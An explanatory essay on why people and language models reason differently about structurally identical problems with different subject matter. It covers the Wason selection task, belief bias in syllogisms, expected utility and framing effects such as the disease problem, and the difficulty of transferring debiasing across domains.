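# Why language models reason well about some subjects and badly about equivalent ones, and whether debiasing carries over

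## When two problems count as the same, and what a content effect is

People often solve a problem about one subject and then fail a problem with the same structure about another. Psychologists have studied this pattern since the 1960s, mostly with logic puzzles and probability questions, and researchers have since found it in language models. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) write in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* that people reason more accurately about familiar, believable or concrete situations than about unfamiliar, unbelievable or abstract ones. Because models show the same pattern, a correction that works on a model's mistakes in one subject may fail in the next.

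Suppose a player can have either 10 game tokens for certain or an even chance of 20 tokens or none. A clinic can have either 10 doses of a scarce medicine for certain or an even chance of 20 doses or none. The numbers are the same in both cases, and each gamble averages 10 (half of 20 plus half of 0), which equals the certain option. Must the player and the clinic make the same choice?

A choice between 10 sure doses of medicine and an even chance of 20 or none is not necessarily the same problem as that choice made with tokens that the player can swap for coins at a fixed rate. The word "medicine" doesn't settle this, because the answer depends on what the doses do. If ten patients are waiting and each needs one dose, the sure option treats all of them, while the gamble treats either all ten (with ten doses left over) or nobody, so the clinic should take the sure doses. If there is a single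 patient who needs a full course of 20 doses, and anything less does nothing, then 10 doses are worthless and the clinic should gamble. If forty patients need one dose each, both options treat ten people on average, and the problem looks much more like the one about tokens.

### Isomorphic problems, debiasing and transfer

Two problems are isomorphic if they have the same structure and the same correct solution procedure but are about different things. *ISOSCI* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026), a set of paired science questions for testing language models, gives a stricter formal definition. The two problems must come from different sciences, share a type of structure, and require none of the same specialist knowledge. Each item of knowledge in one problem must also match exactly one item in the other, so that swapping every item for its partner turns one solution into the other.

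In one pair of problems from Abdaljalil and colleagues, the first asks for the pressure of 2.0 moles of an ideal gas that fills 49.2 litres at 300 kelvin, and the second asks for the pH of a 0.10 molar solution of a weak acid with a dissociation constant of 1.8 × 10⁻⁵. In both, the solver recalls a formula, substitutes the values and computes. The answers are about 1.0 atmosphere and a pH of about 2.87, so isomorphic problems can have different answers as long as they are solved by the same steps. Those steps can match quite loosely, since the gas problem needs multiplication and division while the acid problem needs a square root and a logarithm. A solver who gets only the gas problem right may not know the acid formula, or may have made a mistake with the logarithm. Abdaljalil and colleagues keep to problems of three to five steps because the matching is practical to verify at that length,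 and nobody has an easy way to verify it for long problems.

Isomorphic problems can differ greatly in difficulty, which is why *Thinking With a Mouse* likens them to optical illusions. That study retold the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, with monsters and globes. People who could manipulate the display directly solved it in half the time of those using pencil and paper. So layout can matter as well as story, and a comparison of two stories should use the same layout for both.

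A content effect is a change in how a person or model answers a problem, or how well, caused by a change in its subject matter while its structure stays the same. Lampinen and colleagues use the term more narrowly, to mean that people or models reason better when the content supports the correct inference and worse when it conflicts with it. Their definition applies only to problems with a correct answer. The broader one also covers a person or model that is cautious when a problem involves doses but takes more risk when an equivalent problem involves tokens, even if neither choice is wrong on its own. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) lists three kinds of reasoning in which psychologists have documented content effects in people: syllogisms (arguments with two premises and a conclusion), the Wason selection task (a card puzzle about testing a rule),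 and reasoning from statistical evidence.

A scenario's content domain is its subject area, such as medicine, sport or investment. Debiasing is any prompt, training or other intervention meant to bring answers closer to a norm of rationality, the standard used to judge them. Transfer is improvement on problems unlike those in the training. If a model is trained to weigh gambles over tokens correctly, improvement on gambles over gift vouchers is near transfer, and improvement on problems about vaccine stocks or insurance claims is far transfer. The line between near and far is not sharp. *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002), a review of a century of research on people, sorts transfer along nine dimensions and rejects the idea of a single effect size for far transfer. It concludes that there is substantial evidence of transfer under some conditions, but that for many key questions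 the conditions that matter have not been tested.

Debiasing a language model means intervening somewhere in how it is made or used. A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of text. In pretraining, developers adjust its internal numbers until it predicts a very large body of text well. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Pretraining is the obvious place for content effects to arise because, as Lampinen and colleagues point out, it gives a model estimates of which sequences of words are likely, and these often mirror human knowledge and beliefs. Chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. Telling a model to think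 step by step can produce it, and some models have a setting that turns extended reasoning on or off.

### Three norms of rationality

Validity is the norm for deductive arguments. An argument from premises $P_1, \dots, P_n$ to a conclusion $C$ is valid when

$$\text{there is no possible case in which } P_1, \dots, P_n \text{ are all true and } C \text{ is false.}$$

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* sets out the dominant view among logicians, that an argument's validity depends only on its form. "All A are B; no B are C; so no A are C" is valid when A, B and C are tigers, mammals and scaly creatures. It is also valid when they are spider monkeys, elephants and animals, although both premises and the conclusion are then false. "All popes reside at the Vatican; John Paul II resides at the Vatican; so John Paul II is a pope" is invalid, although all three statements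 were true in his lifetime. An argument of the same form concludes that the Earth is a basketball because both are round. Someone who accepts the pope argument but rejects the basketball one shows belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument valid because its conclusion is believable.

Bayes' rule is the norm for revising a probability in the light of evidence. For a hypothesis $H$ and evidence $E$, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives it in this form:

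$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(H)\,P(E \mid H)}{P(H)\,P(E \mid H) + P(\neg H)\,P(E \mid \neg H)}$$

The term $P(H)$ is the prior, or base rate, which is the probability of the hypothesis before considering the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Bayes' Theorem* describes a drug test that correctly identifies 95% of heroin users and 90% of non-users, in a population where 3% use heroin. A random person who tests positive is a user with probability 0.0285 / (0.0285 + 0.097), or about 0.23. If half the population used heroin, the probability would be about 0.90.

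For choices under uncertainty the norm is expected utility, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines for an act $A$ as

$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

Here $P_A(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the chooser does $A$, and $U(o)$ is how much that outcome is worth to the chooser. Expected value is the same sum with the amount itself (tokens, ducats, doses) in place of $U(o)$.

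The two can part company. Let the player's utility be the square root of the number of tokens, so that each extra token is worth a little less than the one before. The sure 10 then has utility 3.16, and the gamble has ½ × 4.47 = 2.24. The player should take the sure tokens although the averages are equal. The gamble's certainty equivalent, the sure amount that the player values exactly as much as the gamble, is 2.24 squared, or 5 tokens. A risk-neutral player chooses by expected value alone, so for that player the certainty equivalent is 10. (Such a player is indifferent between the two options and may pick either, which makes the certainty equivalent a better thing to ask for than a single choice.)

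The right choice can also depend on wealth. In an example that goes back to Daniel Bernoulli in 1738, a lottery ticket costs 9,000 ducats and gives an even chance of 20,000 or nothing. Its expected value is 10,000, and Bernoulli thought it a reasonable purchase for a rich man but not for a poor one. If utility is the logarithm of total wealth, someone with a million ducats should buy the ticket, because an even chance of ending up with 991,000 or 1,011,000 is worth as much to them as a sure 1,000,950. Someone with 10,000 should not, because an even chance of ending up with 1,000 or 21,000 is worth only as much as a sure 4,583.

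Multiplying every utility in a choice problem by a positive number $a$ and adding a constant $b$ gives an isomorphic problem under this norm, because every act's expected utility becomes $a \cdot EU + b$ and the order of the acts stays the same. So "medicine matters more than tokens" is not by itself a reason to choose differently. If every dose from the first to the twentieth is worth a thousand tokens, the right choice is the same. A change in the relative spacing of the utilities can change the right choice, as with the ten patients or the 20-dose course.

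Two stories can also rank their outcomes in the same order and still be different problems. The encyclopedia's example is a walker who may take an umbrella when there is a 60% chance of rain. If walking dry and unburdened is worth 10, dry with the umbrella 5, and wet 0, then taking the umbrella is better, with an expected value of 5 against 4 for leaving it at home. If the values are 8, 4 and 2 instead, the outcomes keep the same order, but leaving the umbrella at home is better, with an expected value of 4.4 against 4.

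### Irrelevant, relevant and task-changing content

Before anyone calls a difference between two answers an error, they need to know what the change of content did to the problem.

Content is irrelevant to validity, so a solver who gives different verdicts on the arguments about tigers and spider monkeys has made a mistake in one of them. A few cases are disputed. "Juan is a bachelor, so he is not married" seems valid, though its surface form, "x is F, so x is not G", is not valid in general. The usual replies add a hidden premise or expand "bachelor" into "adult unmarried male". An experimenter can avoid the issue by choosing words whose meanings are not linked in this way.

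Content is relevant when it changes an input to the norm, most plainly a utility. Background probabilities are also inputs. If a question about a positive test leaves out the base rate, the right answer differs between a rare disease and a common one, and a solver who draws on knowledge of the disease is doing what Bayes' rule requires. Once the problem states the base rate, there is mostly no longer a justification for using that knowledge. Duties can also be relevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains that the character of an act, such as the fact that it involves lying, can count as a feature of every outcome the act might have. Suppose the clinic has forty patients, values each dose equally, and has promised the ten sure doses to ten of them. If breaking the promise is as bad as losing three doses, the gamble is worth ½ × (20 − 3) + ½ × (0 − 3)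 = 7, which is less than the ten sure doses, so the clinic should decline it.

This opens a loophole. Someone who takes the sure tokens on Monday and the gamble on Tuesday looks inconsistent, but the inconsistency disappears if "winning on a Tuesday" counts as a different outcome from "winning on a Monday". With enough redescription, any set of choices fits expected utility, and the norm then rules out nothing. One response is to limit which differences between outcomes a chooser may reasonably care about, but the expected utility formula cannot supply those limits. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2017) argues that standard decision theory assumes the description of a problem captures everything relevant to the chooser, and so cannot settle whether the description is legitimate. Whoever judges the answers has to decide that, preferably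 before seeing them. A defence of the clinic's caution should name the utility, duty or probability that differs from the token case and explain the direction of the difference. For example, the fact that ten patients are waiting explains why a clinic would be cautious, but not why it would gamble.

Transfer is not always desirable when a problem's content affects the right answer. A model trained to be risk neutral with tokens will rightly prefer a 50% chance of 20 tokens to a certain 9. If it carries that habit over to a clinic with ten patients, it will give up nine certain treatments for a 50% chance of treating all ten patients and a 50% chance of treating nobody.

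Finally, new content can give the solver a different problem from the one the experimenter intended. Lampinen and colleagues warn that replacing familiar words with nonsense words to remove content substantially alters the inferences required in some cases, above all in the Wason task. Replacing a descriptive rule, about what is the case, with a deontic rule, about what must or may be done, can also change the problem, because checking whether a rule is true differs from catching people who break it.

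Wording alone can do this too. The best-developed example is framing effects, in which people choose differently when the same outcomes are described differently, typically as gains or as losses. Descriptions also affect ratings. People think better of a basketball player who "made 40%" of his shots than of one who "missed 60%". Fisher (2023), in *Description invariance*, doubts that this is irrational. A reader may take "made 40%" to mean at least 40% and "missed 60%" to mean at least 60%. The two sentences may then describe different players, so the reader is solving a different task. Or the reader may know that speakers tend to say "made" when a player did well compared with others, and so learn something from the choice of word, which makes the wording relevant content. Neither defence applies to Fisher's example of a shopper who has tried on a dress and rates its fit more highly after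 hearing that it is a Givenchy.

The "at least" reading cannot fully explain framing effects, since Fisher herself cites experiments in which they survive more precise wording. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, the psychologists who made framing effects famous, proposed a simpler check: two descriptions should lead to the same choice if the chooser, on reflection, would see them as the same problem. Fisher objects that seeing both descriptions side by side may change how people read each one. The objection is fair, but she offers it as speculation, and the check remains useful for the tokens and the doses. If a chooser who sees both versions can't say what differs, a gap between the two certainty equivalents is hard to defend.

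The category depends on the question as well as the story. If the question is which option yields more doses on average, the medicine is as irrelevant as the spider monkeys. The options tie, and any other answer is wrong. But the number of patients, the promises made to them and the reliability of the supplier all bear on which option the clinic should choose.

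## Laboratory experiments on how people reason about rules and arguments

Much of what psychologists know about content effects in people comes from a card puzzle called the Wason selection task, which Peter Wason introduced in 1966 and studied in further experiments published in 1968. In the version that Lampinen and colleagues describe, a participant sees four cards showing D, F, 3 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other, and the participant must pick the cards that need turning over to test it.

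### The four cards

The D card needs turning over, because any number other than 3 on its back would break the rule. The F card does not, since the rule covers only cards with a D. The 3 card does not need turning over either, though most people get this wrong. Either a D or an F on its back would fit the rule, because the rule allows other letters to have a 3 as well. The 7 card needs turning over, because a D on its back would break the rule.

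Psychologists write p for the "if" part of the rule and q for the "then" part. The four cards then show p, not-p, q and not-q, and the correct answer is p and not-q, because a rule of this form fails in only one case:

$$p \rightarrow q \ \text{ is false exactly when } p \text{ is true and } q \text{ is false}$$

Most people choose the D, and far more of them add the 3 than the 7. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual success rate below 10%, while *Domain-specific reasoning* (Gigerenzer and Hug, 1992) gives below 20% as typical for rules about letters and numbers. Lampinen and colleagues cite a study in which even mathematics undergraduates and academic mathematicians got fewer than half of their answers right. In their own recent experiment, which mixed arbitrary rules with realistic ones, people did no better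 than chance overall. Those who took longer did better, mainly on the realistic rules.

Wason first explained the error as confirmation bias. He thought people looked for cards that fit the rule, so they turned over the D hoping for a 3 and the 3 hoping for a D. Jonathan Evans and his colleagues later proposed matching bias, in which people pick the cards that the rule mentions. The two explanations predict the same choices for the rule about D and 3, but different choices when the rule contains a "not".

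Abe and colleagues illustrate this with a rule that if one side of a card has an odd number, the other does not have an uppercase letter. Suppose the cards show 7, 8, D and d. Someone looking for confirmation should pick the 7 and the d, since a lowercase letter fits the rule. Someone who matches should pick the 7 and the D, and people do tend to pick those. As it happens, the 7 and the D are also the correct answer, because an odd number with an uppercase letter is exactly what would break this rule. So people can get a harder-looking rule right by overlooking the word "not", and a correct choice of cards is weak evidence that someone reasoned correctly. (Abe and colleagues find errors of the matching kind in language models as well.)

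### Beer, postage and haddock

In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox of the University of Florida asked participants to solve the puzzle as police officers looking for underage drinkers in a bar. The rule was one such as "if a person is drinking beer, then that person must be over 21". If the cards represent a beer drinker, a soda drinker, a 25-year-old and a 16-year-old, the officer should check the beer drinker's age and the 16-year-old's drink, which are again the p and not-q cards. Matching bias would have led participants to choose the beer drinker and the 25-year-old. According to the science magazine Nautilus, 75% of participants solved this version.

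Two experiments from the early 1970s seemed to support the idea that people reason better about familiar things. One used a rule about journeys to different cities, and the other used a rule about the stamps needed on sealed and unsealed letters, which reflected a real difference in British postage. Griggs and Cox could not reproduce either result with American participants, according to Psychology in Action's *Psychology Classics*.

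Other familiar content did no better. In *The logic of social exchange*, Cosmides (1989) counted the earlier experiments on rules about food, transport, school and similar subjects. Three had found a substantial benefit over abstract rules, two a weak one and fourteen none. A rule about what people drink with haddock, for example, did not help, though everything in it was familiar. All sixteen experiments found a substantial effect when the rule said that a person must meet some requirement to get a benefit, as in the drinking-age rule. Cosmides was defending a theory about such rules and sorted the experiments herself, so the sixteen-out-of-sixteen result may make the theory look slightly stronger than it is. The fourteen failures are enough to reject the idea that familiar objects by themselves make the logic easy.

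### Why the drinking rule is easier

Griggs and Cox thought people do well when a problem reminds them of past experience with its content, with the relationship in the rule, and with a case that broke the rule. Florida students can easily remember a teenager drinking beer, but few people remember anyone drinking the wrong thing with haddock. Memory could also explain the erratic results with journeys. Students in London might have travelled to Leeds or Manchester by both car and train, while students in Plymouth, where later experiments found little or no effect, were less likely to have made the trip. Griggs and Cox admitted that this was speculation, and such differences are easy to find once the results are known.

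Cosmides tested the memory account with rules that no participant could have met before. One rule was that if a man eats cassava root, he must have a tattoo on his face. In one story, cassava root was a rationed benefit that men had to earn by getting the tattoo. In another, tattooed men simply lived in a different place from men without tattoos, and perhaps ate whatever grew nearby. The rule had the same wording in both stories. Of 24 Harvard undergraduates, 75% chose p and not-q when the rule set a condition for a benefit, and 21% did when it was a description. In a second experiment, where the benefit came from a private bargain between two people, the figures were 71% and 25%. For the same students, the figures on a familiar transport rule were only 46% and 38%.

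A defender of the memory account can answer that the cassava story reminded students of other rationed things, and that they reasoned by analogy. Cosmides anticipates this reply and objects that no result could count against the theory unless it specifies which analogies people will draw. She is right, but memory may still play a part when the content is familiar.

Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak had proposed in 1985 that people rely on something between particular memories and formal logic, which they called pragmatic reasoning schemas. These are general rules that people pick up from dealing with recurring kinds of situation, such as getting permission. The permission schema has four parts:

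- if someone takes the action, they must meet the precondition
- if they do not take the action, they need not meet it
- if they meet the precondition, they may take the action
- if they do not meet it, they must not take the action

Only the first and last parts require checking cards, namely p and not-q. Someone with this schema therefore chooses the logically correct cards without knowing any logic.

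Cheng and Holyoak tested the idea with a permission rule that had no concrete content. Participants imagined being an authority checking regulations of the form "if one is to take action A, then one must first satisfy precondition P", and 61% of them chose correctly, against 19% for a rule about letters and numbers on cards. Cheng and Holyoak had also tested odd rules with and without a stated purpose. One required travellers entering a country to have cholera on a list of diseases on their form, and another required a 20-cent stamp on sealed letters. When the purpose was stated, 85 to 90% of participants solved the problem, clearly more than when it was not.

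The weakness of the abstract experiment is its control. Cosmides points out that the permission problem gave readers a role and then restated the rule in other words, while the problem about letters and numbers did neither. She suggested a control in which a scientist checks whether rules of the form "if one takes action A, then situation B will occur" are true. Noveck and O'Brien (1996), in *To What Extent Do Pragmatic Reasoning Schemas Affect Performance on Wason's Selection Task?*, raised a similar objection and varied the richness of the problem separately from the type of rule. Kroger, Cheng and Holyoak (1993) defended the schemas in *Evoking the Permission Schema*. They examined two such features, a story about checking for violations and cards that state a negation outright ("has not met the precondition") rather than leaving readers to infer it, and argued that these features matter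 because they help bring the permission schema to mind. This reply is coherent, but it makes the schema harder to test, since a failure can now mean that the wording did not evoke it.

Cosmides proposed more narrowly that people have a procedure, shaped by natural selection, for catching cheats in social exchange. It picks out anyone who has taken a benefit and anyone who has not paid the cost. To distinguish this from a general improvement in logic, she reversed the cassava rule to "if a man has a tattoo on his face, then he eats cassava root". Paying the cost is now p and taking the benefit is q, so a search for cheats leads to the not-p and q cards, while the logically correct cards are still p and not-q.

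| Rule, with 24 students in each experiment | Chose p and not-q | Chose not-p and q |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, as a social law | 75% | 0% |
| Standard, as a private bargain | 71% | 0% |
| Reversed, as a social law | 4% | 67% |
| Reversed, as a private bargain | 0% | 75% |

People almost never choose not-p and q on other kinds of problems, and only one person did so in all four experiments. So the cassava story led students to look for men who ate cassava root without a tattoo, whether or not logic recommended the same cards, rather than making them more logical. Their answers to the reversed rule may not be mistakes, though. Read literally, the reversed sentence allows a man without a tattoo to eat cassava root, but under the law in the story he clearly must not. A student who checks for such men is enforcing that law and ignoring the sentence that expresses it badly.

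Cheng and Holyoak (1989) replied that the cholera rule, a precaution against disease, helps people reason even though it involves no exchange. Cosmides can answer that entry to the country is a benefit and the health check a requirement, since her definition of a social contract covers someone who must "meet a requirement" rather than give something up. But a social contract defined that broadly looks very much like a permission.

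The answers to the reversed rule do not decide between the two theories either. Holyoak and Cheng (1995) discuss how a change of perspective can flip people's choices from p and not-q to not-p and q. Take a firm's rule that an employee who works at the weekend gets a weekday off. An employee will look for colleagues who worked and got no day off, which is p and not-q. The employer will look for people who took the day off without having worked, which is not-p and q. Cosmides would say that both are looking for cheats. Holyoak and Cheng can say that the rule gives one party a permission and the other an obligation, and that each party checks what matters to it.

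Dan Sperber, Francesco Cara and Vittorio Girotto argued in 1995 that both theories were too specialised. They proposed that people draw whatever consequence of a rule comes to mind easily and seems worth knowing, then choose the cards that bear on it, rather than working out what would falsify the rule. A rule about D and 3 brings to mind a card with a D and a 3. The drinking rule brings to mind an underage drinker, who is easy to picture and whom a police officer wants to find. If so, an ordinary descriptive rule should also become easy once its exceptions are easy to think of and matter to the reader. In one of their stories, a machine had been printing the wrong letters on the backs of cards with a 6, and its repairer now says that if a card has a 6 on the front, it has an E on the back. Readers naturally look for a 6 without an E, and people did much better on this version than on Wason's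 original, although the story involves no permission or exchange.

Relevance is loosely defined, so any problem that people find easy could be called relevant afterwards. Sperber and his colleagues met this objection in the right way, by varying how much effort a problem took and how much its exceptions mattered, and predicting in advance which versions would be easier. A supporter of Cosmides could still fairly reply that something must make underage drinkers so easy to think of and so interesting, and that it could be a procedure for detecting cheats.

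All of these accounts treat p and q as the wrong answer to Wason's puzzle. Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater disputed that in 1994. They proposed that people treat the cards as a sample and choose those that would tell them most about whether p and q go together in general. Let $M$ stand for which of two hypotheses is true: either every p comes with q, or p and q have nothing to do with each other. The expected gain from turning over card $c$ is

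$$G(c) = H(M) - \sum_{d} P(d \mid c)\, H(M \mid c, d)$$

where $d$ is what might be on the back and $H$ is the remaining uncertainty about $M$, measured in bits. It is 1 bit if the two hypotheses are equally likely and 0 if one of them is certain.

Suppose, in a simplified version of the model, that the hypotheses start out equally likely and that 10% of things are p and 20% are q. The gains are then 0.61 bits for the p card, 0.15 for q, 0.05 for not-q and 0.01 for not-p, which is also the order of the cards' popularity in Wason's task. Similarly, to find out whether a rare mushroom causes a rash, it makes more sense to ask people with the rash (q) what they ate than to ask everybody without one (not-q). If instead 70% of things are p and 80% are q, the not-q card gives 0.49 bits and the q card only 0.03.

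The explanation depends on people assuming that p and q are rare, and experiments that varied the frequencies have had mixed results. A simpler problem is that the standard question is about only four cards, and turning over the q card cannot reveal whether any of them breaks the rule. Oaksford and Chater's best reply is that everyday "if" rules nearly always cover an open-ended class of things, so people apply a habit that is sensible elsewhere. This makes their answer easier to excuse, but they are still answering a different question from Wason's. For rules about conduct, Oaksford and Chater replace information with expected utility, since an officer in a bar gains something by catching an underage drinker and nothing by checking a 25-year-old.

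### Catching rule-breakers and testing rules

The drinking rule and the rule about D and 3 have corresponding correct cards, but they are probably not the same problem. A 16-year-old with a beer has broken the drinking rule, which remains in force, whereas a 7 with a D on its back shows that the card rule is false. Noveck and O'Brien describe this as the difference between reasoning from a rule and reasoning about one.

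Testing whether a rule is true gives people more to decide than checking whether anyone has broken it, because they have to settle what the rule claims, and ordinary English can be ambiguous. Someone who takes "if D, then 3" to mean "D if, and only if, 3" ought to turn over all four cards. Someone who takes it as a rough generalisation will not think that one exception refutes it. Few people would interpret a legal drinking age as a rough generalisation.

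Cosmides's experiments suggest that the difference in task does not explain the whole gap. Every problem asked students to look for violations of the rule, including the problems about letters and numbers, and every story put the reader in the position of a detective. Even so, only 12 to 33% of students solved the abstract problems. But the two stories still differ in what it means to break the rule, as well as in subject matter. In the descriptive cassava story, a man who eats the root without having a tattoo does nothing wrong and only makes a generalisation false.

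Comparing one deontic rule with another would be a cleaner test of content. Abe and colleagues use the example "if blood is spilled, the nurse must wear gloves". If people caught underage drinkers but missed the nurse without gloves, subject matter would be the likely explanation. The drinking rule and Wason's original also differ in task, which explains at least part of the difference in performance.

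### Belief bias in syllogisms

Experiments on syllogisms mostly escape this problem, because participants always judge whether the conclusion follows. *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (Evans, Barston and Pollard, 1983) is the classic study. One pair of premises was "no addictive things are inexpensive" and "some cigarettes are inexpensive". It follows that some cigarettes are not addictive, which people find hard to believe. It does not follow that some addictive things are not cigarettes, which they find easy to believe. (The premises would still be true if every addictive thing were an expensive cigarette and some cheap cigarettes were not addictive.) Swapping "cigarettes" and "addictive things" in the premises makes the believable conclusion valid and the unbelievable one invalid.

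The percentages of conclusions that people accepted as following from the premises were:

| Experiment of Evans and colleagues | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, 24 people | 92% | 46% | 92% | 8% |
| Second, 64 people | 86% | 62% | 66% | 13% |
| Third, 32 people | 91% | 53% | 67% | 6% |

Believability affected how often people accepted both valid and invalid arguments, but it had a larger effect on invalid ones. In the first experiment, it changed acceptance by 46 percentage points for valid arguments and by 84 for invalid ones. Validity also affected acceptance, though in that experiment it made no difference when the conclusion was believable.

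At the time, some psychologists thought that people reason well, but from premises they have misread. *The belief-bias effect in formal reasoning* (Revlin, Leirer and colleagues, 1980) accounted for 80% of students' decisions in one experiment by assuming that each student applied rational rules to their own reading of the premises. A typical misreading turns "all A are B" into "all B are A". To rule out this explanation, Evans and colleagues used only premises that mean the same in either direction, such as "no A are B". They also gave one group the premises without the newspaper-style passage around them, and in the third experiment they stressed that answers must rest on the given information alone. Belief bias persisted despite all these changes.

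*The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*, by Newstead, Pollard and colleagues, gives two main explanations for why belief matters more when an argument is invalid. People may accept a conclusion they like without checking it, and examine the logic only when they dislike it. Or they may misunderstand what "follows" requires. An invalid conclusion need not contradict the premises, so someone who doesn't see that the premises must *force* the conclusion may feel free to go with belief. Evans and colleagues add a third possibility. In their ratings, the believable conclusions came near the top of a seven-point scale, while the unbelievable ones averaged only about a point below the middle, so belief may have encouraged people to accept conclusions more strongly than disbelief encouraged them to reject them.

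Later studies measured response times. Robison and Unsworth (2016), in *Individual differences in working memory capacity and resistance to belief bias*, tested 157 people and found them slower and less accurate when validity and believability conflicted. If people accepted believable conclusions without checking the logic, we would expect them to answer quickly when those conclusions were invalid. *Belief-Logic Conflict Resolution in Syllogistic Reasoning* uses similar evidence to argue that people process logic and belief in parallel, and that resolving a conflict between them takes time. If so, many people who give the answer that fits their beliefs have at least registered that something is wrong.

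Belief does not interfere with every inference. Lampinen and colleagues asked people to complete sentences such as "if puddles are bigger than seas, then..." by choosing between "seas are bigger than puddles" and "seas are smaller than puddles". People were accurate, with no detectable difference when the premise was absurd. An experiment may therefore find no content effect only because its problems were too easy.

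### What these designs can show about the cause

Each student in Cosmides's first experiment read one unfamiliar rule in a story about earning a benefit and another in a descriptive story, while other students read the same two rules with the stories swapped. The gap of 54 percentage points is therefore good evidence that the story made the difference. But the stories differ in several ways at once. Turning cassava root into a rationed benefit also creates a permission, gives someone a motive to cheat and makes the exceptions more interesting. The experiment ruled out the simpler memory account, which predicted no difference, but left three other theories possible.

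Small details of a story can change the right answer without the experimenter noticing. In pilot versions of her private bargains, Cosmides forgot to mention that one party received the benefit before giving anything in return. Participants then checked only whether the benefit had changed hands. Several explained that an honest trader would refuse to trade if the other side brought nothing, so there would be no cheater to catch. Their answer counts as an error under the scoring, but it is good reasoning about the situation as they understood it.

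People's explanations give some evidence of how they reached their answers. In the second experiment of Evans and colleagues, 24 of the 29 people who accepted a valid but unbelievable conclusion mentioned both premises, compared with 1 of the 19 who rejected it. Those 24 may have reached the logical answer by attending to the premises, or they may have cited the premises to justify an answer they already had. People who thought aloud while solving the problem showed much the same pattern as those who explained themselves afterwards, which makes it less likely that they were only justifying their answers but doesn't rule it out.

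These experiments do not show where the underlying abilities come from. Cummins (1996) lists acquired schemas, evolved modules and strategies for building mental models as rival explanations of why reasoning varies with content. Harvard undergraduates have both evolved brains and nearly twenty years' experience of social rules, so testing them cannot separate the effects of evolution from those of learning. Cosmides acknowledges that her experiments do not test how the procedures develop, and she relies on evolutionary arguments instead. Training studies can at least test whether people can learn a schema and apply it to new topics.

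Each of Cosmides's four experiments used two unfamiliar rules, one about cassava root and tattoos and the other about duiker meat and ostrich eggshells. Testing more students would make the percentages for those two rules more precise, but only experiments with more stories could show whether people reason the same way about other exchanges, such as sharing childcare or borrowing a car.

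## How people's risk choices change with the subject of the choice

Expected utility theory allows people to differ in how cautious they are, so an experimenter can seldom mark a single choice between gambles as an error, unlike the choice to turn over the 3 card in the Wason selection task. But a pair of choices can violate the theory if both involve the same outcomes and only the wording differs.

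### The disease problem

The standard example comes from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981). Students at two North American universities imagined that the United States was preparing for a disease that threatened to kill 600 people. They chose between two programmes, described to one group in terms of lives saved and to another in terms of deaths.

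| Description | Sure option | Risky option | Chose sure | Chose risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 people) | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance that 600 will be saved, 2/3 chance that nobody will | 72% | 28% |
| Deaths (155 people) | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody will die, 2/3 chance that 600 will | 22% | 78% |

If 200 of the 600 people survive, 400 die, so the two sure options have the same outcome. Both risky options leave all 600 alive with probability 1/3 and nobody alive with probability 2/3. Someone whose utility is the square root of the number of survivors gets an expected utility of 14.1 from the sure option and 8.2 from the gamble, and should take the sure option under either description. A risk-seeking person should gamble under both. As Kühberger (2023) points out in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, preferring the 200 sure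 lives is consistent with expected utility. Switching to the gamble when the description changes violates it. No student saw both versions, but if the two groups were alike, at least half of all people would switch, because the 72% who chose the sure option under one description and the 78% who chose the gamble under the other must overlap by at least 50 percentage points.

Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is prospect theory, in which people value gains and losses from a reference point rather than final outcomes. Each extra gain adds less than the one before, and each extra loss hurts less than the one before. In a version from 1992, the value of a gain is its size to the power 0.88. The 200 saved lives are then worth 106, and a one-third chance of 600 is worth 93, so the sure option wins. For deaths, the same power gives a disvalue of 195 for the sure 400 and 186 for the gamble, so the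 gamble wins. (The full theory also makes losses count for more than gains and adjusts the probabilities.)

There is an innocent explanation for some of the switching. Both options save 200 people on average, so a person who cares only about that average is indifferent and can let the wording break the tie at no cost. Another problem in the same paper closes this escape. It asked 150 people to make two choices together:

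- a sure gain of $240, or a 25% chance of gaining $1,000
- a sure loss of $750, or a 75% chance of losing $1,000

Most people (73%) chose the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% chose the opposite pair, which gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, and so is $10 better whatever happens. When Tversky and Kahneman showed the combined gambles to another 86 people, all of them chose the better pair. So treating gains and losses differently can cost people money.

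### Whether "200 saved" means "at least 200"

The two versions of the disease problem are equivalent only if "200 people will be saved" means exactly 200 and "400 people will die" means exactly 400. The psychologist David Mandel challenged this reading in 2014. If the numbers mean "at least", between 200 and 600 people survive in the first version and between 0 and 200 in the second. Anyone who reads the sentences this way has a good reason to take the sure option in the version about lives saved and the gamble in the version about deaths.

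*Communicating numeric quantities in context* (Mandel, 2015) describes an experiment in which people chose between options for saving 600 people in a war-torn region, then reported how they had read the number in the sure option. 64% said it meant "at least", 30% "exactly" and 6% "at most". Framing affected choices only among the "at least" readers. When the sure options gave both halves of the outcome (200 saved and 400 not saved), "at least" readings fell to 24% and the framing effect disappeared.

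A detail of the story can also change how people interpret the numbers. When people were told in the disease problem that only 200 vaccines would be available, 71% took "200 saved" to mean at most 200, and 64% took "400 will die" to mean at least 400. These readings are equivalent because both mean that no more than 200 people survive. An earlier experiment with the vaccine story found no framing effect.

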